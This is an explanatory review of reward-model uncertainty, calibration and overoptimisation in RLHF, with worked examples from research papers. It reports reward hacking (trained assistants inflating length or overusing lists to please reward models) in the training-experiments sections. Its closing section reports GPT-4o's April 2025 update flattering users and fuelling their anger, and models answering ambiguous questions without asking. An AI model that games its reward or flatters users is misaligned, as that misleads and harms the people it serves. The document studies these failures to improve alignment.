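The third method uses *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network. It starts with a language model that developers have trained directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. This model's implied reward for an answer depends on how much training has raised the answer's probability:

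r = λ × log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for the prompt

Here λ sets the scale. *RewardUQ* calculates this reward 20 times, each time switching off a different random part of the embedding just before the final layer, and uses the spread of the 20 results as u.

The fourth method, a *Bayesian last layer*, treats the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and keeps a posterior over the weights. It finds the best-fitting weights and then approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centered on them (the *Laplace approximation*). The posterior is narrow for the weights of features that varied a lot between the answers in the training comparisons, and wide for those of features that varied little.

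Suppose the embedding has only two features, warmth and legal language, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. In each of 100 training comparisons, the two drafts differ by one unit of warmth and have the same amount of legal language. Under *RewardUQ*'s formula, one unit of warmth adds about 0.1 to the uncertainty of a new draft, while one unit of legal language adds 1.

This method takes little computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it after ordinary training to a scoring layer with about 512 weights. The resulting interval reflects only uncertainty about those weights, so if the embedding contains nothing about legal language, the interval can't widen when legal language appears.

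*RewardUQ* also simplifies the formula by giving every comparison a weight of 1, which saves computation. The full formula uses a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so the weight is never more than a quarter. The simplification doesn't change the score, but it makes each comparison contribute at least four times as much to narrowing the posterior, which is the opposite of tempering.

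Small ensembles give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. The same formula, √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, gives 53% for eight members and 32% for 20.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the outcome happened, and averages the gaps:

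ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |actual rate − average prediction|

Suppose a reward model gives its higher-scoring draft a 60% chance of being the one people choose in 600 comparisons, and a 90% chance in another 400. People choose that draft 58% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points.

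A model can have a low ECE without being useful. One that gave 50% to every comparison would have an ECE of zero if the order of the drafts were random. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score and the logarithmic loss, which also reward a model for telling cases apart.

*RewardUQ* adds a measure for scores given as intervals. It calls a prediction *confident* if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. If a warm draft scores 2.0 ± 0.5 and a curt one 0.8 ± 0.5, the intervals run from 1.5 to 2.5 and from 0.3 to 1.3. They don't overlap, so the model confidently predicts that people prefer the warm draft. If the rater preferred the curt one, the prediction is *confident false*. The confident false rate is the share of all test comparisons with confident false predictions.

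A model could bring that rate to zero by giving every answer a very wide interval. *RewardUQ* therefore combines it with the rate of confident true predictions in a ranking score:

score = CT / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

CT is the confident true rate, CF is the confident false rate, and A is accuracy. A separate *bound calibration error* measures how far the actual preference rates fall outside the intervals.

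### An early test of ensembles

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had already shown a weakness in ensembles that expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't detect. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. Each member started as a copy of the same language model with a new random final layer, and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons, with double weight on each.

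The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving then used disagreement between members to choose which 4,096 comparisons to learn from, but this worked no better than choosing them at random.

To find out why, they trained one model on all the human data and used it in place of the human rater. They knew the true probability behind every label this model gave, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error.

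Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar and tended to make the same mistakes because they all came from one pretrained model. A developer could therefore see percentages that were accurate on average and still be unable to tell which predictions came from a lack of knowledge. Gleave and Irving studied only summaries, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the networks in *RewardUQ*'s first ensemble have even more in common, since they all receive the same embedding.

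### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* tested all four methods under the same conditions. The researchers started from two families of models, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. The Qwen3 models were general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, further trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter ensemble and dropout take more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

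They trained each method separately on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset.

The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of small networks did much better with Skywork models, whose embeddings already reflected human preferences. With general Qwen3 models, these two methods did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which also train the language model's internal layers. Most earlier studies started from general models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that those studies could have done better with a different starting model.

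Calibration errors were low, with ECE typically below 0.10 and the bound calibration error below 0.04, although the latter rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the largest Qwen3 model. This is partly due to tuning, since the researchers had filtered out settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback. An ECE just under 0.10 still means that predictions differ from the actual rates by almost ten percentage points on average.

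The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident. But its calibration diagrams, which compare models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, show that the smaller models tend to be slightly overconfident when they are certain. Their predictions mostly stay near 50%, so they are seldom certain.

The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Here are invented figures for two models, as shares of all comparisons:

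| Prediction | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 20% | 70% |
| Right but not confident | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong and confident | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong but not confident | 25% | 6% |

When the smaller model is confident, it is wrong 20% of the time, compared with about 5% for the larger one. But only 17% of the smaller model's mistakes are confident, compared with 40% of the larger one's. Confident mistakes lower the ranking score by 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger one, even though the larger one makes fewer of them.

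*RewardUQ* reports a similar pattern. As models grew, confident false predictions decreased more slowly than confident true ones increased. This may mean that uncertainty estimates catch a smaller share of a large model's mistakes, which matters to a developer who relies on them as a warning. It doesn't show that a large model's confident predictions are less trustworthy than a small model's.

### A confident average of a divided public

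All four methods in *RewardUQ* assume that there is one true reward function and that people's choices vary randomly around it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. After pairs with only ties or slight preferences were excluded, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

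The researchers read two samples of the disputed pairs and found that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, rather than carelessness. Length played a part in 38% of the disputed pairs in one sample and 44% in the other.

Standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. Training on majority votes made the models more confident. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a model trained on majority votes gave its preferred answer an average probability of 66%, compared with 58% for a model trained on every annotator's label.

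Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores could identify disputed pairs. They measured how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5. Models that gave each answer a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and training them on every label didn't help.

A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer did better, scoring 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. The variance represents how much people disagree about the answer. The model predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the standard models did.

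More data would not solve the problem for a reward model that gives each response a single score. Suppose 60% of users strongly prefer warm emails and 40% strongly prefer curt ones. A warm draft then leads by 0.4 points, the same as if every user had a mild preference for warmth. With enough comparisons, a Bayesian last layer would estimate almost no uncertainty in that lead. The estimate would be correct for users as a whole, but an assistant that relied on it to write only warm emails would fail the 40% who prefer curt ones.

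An assistant could ask each user which she prefers, but some automatic judges give lower scores for asking. Zhang and colleagues had a language model give responses to ambiguous requests a score out of ten. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked the user what she meant averaged 6.94.

### From benchmark answers to a trained model's answers

A benchmark measures calibration on a fixed set of answers, but training changes a language model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers gives an *inconsistent* estimate for answers produced later in training. Its errors on the later answers may remain even with unlimited comparisons of the original ones.

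Training also favors high-scoring outputs, and therefore those the reward model overrates most. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one draft in a thousand and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. If a benchmark contains such drafts at the same rate, they appear in about 0.2% of pairs and can add at most 0.2 percentage points to the ECE. But if a system generates a thousand drafts and picks the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is badly overrated, in which case the system will probably pick an overrated draft.

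A formal guarantee can fail for the same reason. Pan and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of intervals so that they cover the known rewards of, say, 90% of a held-out set of answers. The intervals will then cover at least 90% of new rewards on average if the new answers are *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, as random draws from the same source would be. This condition no longer holds when a language model has learned to produce answers that differ from the held-out ones.

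Benchmark accuracy has a similar limitation. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judge models that scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark. A language model trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second got much worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2 and how much it improved the language model.

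Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training. Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from other models, then used it unchanged to train a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. On 25,600 of that language model's answers, the reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074. A judge built on the same underlying model, which took its probabilities directly from its next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141.

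Calibration was worse on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the reward model gave the answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. They could measure this because maths problems have an answer key. To check a reward model's calibration on what people want, a developer would have to keep collecting human judgements of the language model's new answers throughout training.

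## Training experiments: optimising against an uncertain reward model

Training favours answers that the reward model overrates, so too much training can lead to *overoptimisation*, where the reward model's score keeps rising but the answers stop getting better for people. Researchers have measured when this happens and tested the effects of lowering (pessimism) or raising (optimism) the scores of uncertain answers during training.

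### How selection magnifies errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which an assistant writes n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the drafts' true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent errors that average zero and have the same standard deviation. The top-scoring draft out of 100 will then score about 3.5 points above average, of which about 1.8 points are true value and the rest is error.

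Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If values and errors are normally distributed around zero,

expected true value = score × variance of values / (variance of values + variance of errors)

In this case, choosing from more drafts still gives a better result on average, but the improvement is smaller than the scores indicate. Gao and colleagues treat this as a mild form of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

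In their experiments, though, quality eventually fell. They mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model then lengthens its answers past the point where extra length helps.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because measuring this with people would have taken too many labels. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

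They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new model and the original. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand drafts. Two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation. Overoptimisation sets in sooner when b is larger. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gain is 0.90 with ten drafts, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising, so it can't be used to tell when the peak has passed.

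Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Two results were less expected. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep the language model close to the original, worked no better than stopping training early. The researchers warn that the second result may depend on their settings.

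The researchers also used the curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If a developer splits training into k stages and fits a new reward model before each one, the predicted gain rises by b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances from each stage add up. They did not test either assumption.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. GPT-4 judged the answers in this study. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

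Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They model the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, which the learner can tell apart only through M comparisons. For a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

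The formula also suggests stopping optimisation once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, because moving further from the original model cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n sampling, doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies choosing from at most about twice as many drafts.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M. A plain log M fitted that proxy almost equally well, so the experiments show that returns diminish steeply but give weaker evidence for the exact curve. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers, but did not train the language model itself.

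### One formula for optimism and pessimism

These experiments gave each answer a single score. If the developer has a range of plausible scores instead, training still needs one number per answer. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for this number that includes optimism, averaging and pessimism as special cases.

They start from the usual goal in RLHF, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model‖original model)

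Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, unrelated to the β of the noisily rational human. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Now suppose the reward r is uncertain. The optimistic version averages the factor exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. A known reward r* would produce the same factor if exp(r*/β) = E[exp(r/β)], so the effective reward is

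r* = β log E[exp(r/β)]

Because the exponential grows so fast, high scores count for more than low ones, and the result is never below the average score.

The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who replaces the learner's distribution over rewards, P, with a worse one, Q. The adversary pays for departing from P, and chooses Q to minimise

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖P)

The best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and then divides by the total, Z = E[exp(−r/β)]. The logarithm of Q/P is therefore −r/β − log Z. Averaging this over Q and multiplying by β gives a cost of −E_Q[r] − β log Z. When the adversary's average reward is added, the E_Q[r] terms cancel and leave

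r* = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The two results differ only in their signs, so Hahami and colleagues write them together as ±β log E[exp(±r/β)].

Suppose ten reward models score a draft, eight giving it +1 and two giving it −1. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. With β at 0.5, the pessimistic calculation is

−0.5 × log(0.8 × e⁻² + 0.2 × e²) = −0.5 × log 1.586 ≈ −0.23

The adversary has raised the weight of the two critical models from 20% to 93%. The optimistic calculation is

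0.5 × log(0.8 × e² + 0.2 × e⁻²) = 0.5 × log 5.938 ≈ 0.89

If all ten models gave another draft 0.3, its effective reward would be 0.3 under every rule. The disputed draft would therefore have the higher effective reward under averaging and optimism, but the lower one under pessimism.

The formula also explains three rules that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had already tested. They took the average of the scores, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Pessimism approaches the average as β grows, because the adversary's changes become too costly, and approaches the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus variance/(2β). For the disputed draft, the values are:

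| β | Pessimistic | Average minus variance/(2β) | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With β at 0.1, the variance rule gives −2.60, although no model scored the draft below −1, because eight scores of +1 and two of −1 are far from a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, which have too few scores to estimate the shape of the distribution from. They also note that the adversary's β need not equal the KL penalty weight, so a developer can choose the degree of pessimism separately.

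The paper contains no experiments, and the formula's usefulness depends on the range of scores it receives. If all ten models mistakenly gave a bad draft +1, every version of the formula would return +1.

### Tests of pessimism

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with groups of five proxies, which they trained on the same data with different random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. In one version, they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

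With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 drafts, the ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. All three rules (the average, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the score, so pessimism does not explain all of the improvement. But with noisy labels, using the average eventually led to overoptimisation, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

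Under reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without making the final answers noticeably worse. A single proxy reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which made the final answers considerably worse.

The researchers also tracked how much the five proxies' scores differed. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the average score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This supports the idea that a model trained on an average drifts towards answers that some proxies overrate.

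Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

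Ensembles of five reward models worked better when each member was pretrained separately. The researchers used best-of-n sampling to produce summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare them with the original model's summaries. The larger model rated the new summary higher 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with members that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Averaging the members' scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, and taking the minimum was worse. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly in ensembles that are small or have closely related members because it discards all the other scores.

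Some errors survived in every ensemble. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became shorter and dropped numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The individual reward models had the same biases, so disagreement between them didn't reveal these errors.

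*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble of reward models averages out their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. Suppose each model's error has two parts, one independent and one shared by all the models, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1. A penalty on disagreement has the same limitation, because it lowers an answer's score when individual models err but not when they all make the same error.

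### Discounting doubtful scores or asking a stronger judge

*RewardUQ* describes other methods that penalise answers with uncertain scores or remove them from training. Pan and colleagues' method, UARM, instead reduces the influence of uncertain scores. It modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training encourages answers with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one.

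In one of their examples, four answers respond to a request for a short, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long, repetitive one scores 20 and pulls the average up to 9. The long answer's advantage is 1.66 and the good one's is −0.15, so training encourages the long answer and discourages the good one.

UARM treats the width of each score's interval as measurement noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the scores to estimate how much the answers truly differ, which it calls the signal variance. It then multiplies each advantage by

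weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this score)

and divides by the signal's standard deviation instead of the group's. Suppose the noise variance is 144 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.19. But UARM still compares every answer with the unweighted average of 9, so the good answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to about −0.33. Training almost stops encouraging the bad answer, but discourages the good one more than before.

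This is closer to tempering than to pessimism, since an uncertain score loses influence whether it is high or low. The paper's abstract says UARM reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments test only how well it predicts rewards on existing answers. On the half of the answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty, it explained 54.3% of the variation in reward on one dataset, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. The gains on two other datasets were also small. Pan and colleagues leave most tests of the trained language model to future work.

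Another possibility is to send doubtful cases to a stronger judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 6,766 comparisons. Its uncertainty grows as a pair of answers becomes less like the training data. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it gives a verdict.

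They compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Benchmark | No judge | 42–44% of pairs at random | 42–44% most uncertain pairs | Judge decides every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench accuracy | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimate was therefore useful for deciding when to ask the judge, but the benefit was smaller after training. A language model trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended questions. The win rate rose to 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and to 28.5% when it decided a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. On another test, MT-Bench, choosing pairs at random did slightly better than choosing them by uncertainty at one of the three thresholds.

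The judge, DeepSeek-R1, can also be wrong. It was right on 78.9% of the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, but Xu and colleagues treat its verdict as nearly certain unless it is a tie. This replaces an uncertain preference with a confident one, whether or not the verdict is justified.

### Tests of optimism

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide which answers people should compare. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had a small language model write 100 answers to each prompt. An algorithm then chose two of them to show to a simulated rater, and a reward model learned from the rater's choices. They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

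- *Passive exploration* uses two answers just as the language model produces them.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours answers with high scores but ignores uncertainty.
- *Infomax* picks the pair for which the predicted preference is most uncertain.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws a plausible reward function and takes its favourite answer, then draws further reward functions until one favours a different answer.

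Double Thompson sampling reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than passive exploration, and also did better than the other two methods. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax may use comparisons on answers already known to be poor. For example, infomax may compare two bad answers to learn which is worse, while double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best.

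This may help explain why Gleave and Irving gained nothing from choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement. Disagreement shows where the reward model has something to learn, but labelling those comparisons may not help it find better drafts. The two studies also used different models and data, so the rule for choosing comparisons may not be the only reason their results differed.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the language model as new choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction in labels when using a million. Their method also adds a small positive amount to every training signal, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to exploration alone.

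Other methods build optimism into the training objective. *Exploratory preference optimisation* trains a language model directly on comparisons, with a bonus for moving away from answers the original model tends to write. *Value-incentivised preference optimisation* fits a reward function to the comparisons, but favours functions under which the best achievable reward is high. Reversing this preference gives a pessimistic method for use with a fixed dataset.

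The guarantees for such methods are weaker than those for ordinary bandits, partly because a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier regret bounds for optimistic methods grow exponentially with some parameters of the model. It proposes a different way of choosing pairs, whose regret bound grows only polynomially.

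*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the most informative comparisons can be hard for human raters to answer, for example when they have to choose between something very bad and something irrelevant. Raters may also have to wait while the system selects its next question. Simulated raters don't get tired or confused, so experiments that use them may overstate the benefit of asking difficult questions.

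### When each sign is right

Pessimism and optimism suit different situations. Suppose an assistant's usual style is worth 0.3 per email, and a new style has the scores from the earlier example (eight of +1 and two of −1). If nobody will give more feedback, a pessimistic assistant values the new style at −0.23 and keeps the usual one.

But if the new style really had an 80% chance of being worth +1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1, it would be worth 0.6 on average and the assistant should switch. An accurate posterior already accounts for selection. In the example with 100 drafts, a learner that correctly modelled the size of its errors would halve every score, and the draft it chose would be worth its halved score on average.

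Pessimism therefore needs a further justification. One is that a bad email may do more harm than a good one does good. Another is that the reward models may be too confident about the unusual answers that optimisation finds. The experiments support the second justification, but also show that pessimism does little about errors that all the reward models share.

If the user will react to what the assistant tries, a style can be worth testing even when it looks worse. Suppose only two of the ten models score the new style +1 and the other eight score it −1. Its average score is −0.6. If one email is enough to reveal the truth, the assistant can try the new style once and keep it only if it is better. Over 100 emails, this yields

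−0.6 + 99 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43

on average, against 30 from the usual style. The trial is worthwhile if at least eight emails remain.

The optimistic formula does not capture this, because it raises an uncertain score by the same amount whether eight or eight thousand emails remain, and whether or not anyone will respond. With β at 0.5, it values the new style at 0.23, which is below 0.3, so the assistant would never try it. Without new feedback, the extra reward only encourages answers that the reward model may have overrated.

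A developer who can collect new labels could apply optimism to the answers that raters compare and pessimism to those that users receive. Coste and colleagues tested pessimism only with labels collected in advance, and left open whether it would help as much when people keep labelling new answers.

### Models in place of people

Most of these experiments used a model in place of people, either to label the answers or to judge the results:

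| Study | Source of the labels | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 6 billion parameters | The same reward model |
| Coste and colleagues | Reward model, 7 billion parameters | Mainly the same reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | People, for the helpfulness and Reddit tasks | A larger reward model and PaLM 2, a language model |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated rater based on Gemini Pro | The same simulated rater |
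| Xu and colleagues | People, with DeepSeek-R1 for doubtful pairs | Language models |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward model, 70 billion parameters | The same reward model |

A gold model makes the experiments affordable and provides an exact standard of success. But it gives every answer one consistent score, which guarantees that there is a true reward function for the proxy to learn. People, however, disagree with one another and sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this gap between labels and intentions is a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiment leaves out.

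A gold model may also share errors with the proxies. If both overrate lists, a language model that writes more lists will seem to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. PaLM 2, which was not trained on the human comparisons, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. An experiment whose judge resembles its reward models may therefore underestimate overoptimisation.

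A gold model can itself be wrong about unusual answers, so a fall in its score doesn't prove that people would like the answers less. Human ratings of answers from before and after the predicted peak would help settle this. Xu and colleagues also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people rather than to a stronger model, and adding their choices to the reward model's training data.

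## Observations of deployed assistants

In the gold-model experiments, researchers could check a trained model against the reward function they had chosen. A company that releases an assistant has no such reference, so it has to infer from the assistant's behavior and people's reactions whether the assistant serves them well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

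OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift larger. The company calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that repeated the training without the new signal, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

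Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

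By Sunday 27 April, the company knew that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### A bad signal or too much trust in it

The simplest explanation is that the signal was bad. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, and people can like answers that do them no good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Training towards a flawed target can produce a flawed model even if everyone involved doubts the target.

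This is enough to explain the training. Neither account contains evidence that the model held a mistaken belief about what its users wanted. Better uncertainty estimates might not have helped, because a reward model trained on millions of clicks could correctly predict with high confidence that people will approve of flattery.

The decision to release the update looks more like premature certainty. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are similar to the evidence behind the new reward signal. Suppose users prefer a new version 90% of the time if it serves them better, and also 90% of the time if it is merely more agreeable. Their preference then favors neither explanation (the likelihood ratio is 1), and a larger test of the same kind would not distinguish them.

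Expert testers had doubts about the update, and OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to them. It is hard to judge in hindsight how much weight those doubts deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers find good updates slightly off. If they said this about half of all good updates, the remark would be weak evidence against any one of them. But OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so its good results gave it little reason to be confident that the update wasn't sycophantic.

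Both explanations can be true, each of a different step. A misleading signal helped produce the model, and people at OpenAI then relied on tests that could not reveal the problem. OpenAI planned to address both by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, and blocking releases over testers' concerns even when A/B tests look good.

### What a direct answer can mean

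Most other evidence comes from giving an assistant an unclear request and seeing whether it asks for clarification or guesses. These assistants have no explicit posterior over what a user wants, so researchers infer an assistant's confidence from its behaviour.

An assistant sometimes has good reason to guess what a user wants instead of asking. Suppose the right draft is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and answering a question takes away 0.05. The assistant should then guess only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. An assistant that guesses may have good grounds for that confidence, or it may be overconfident. It may also have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and answered anyway because its training rewarded answers.

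In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time. The models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

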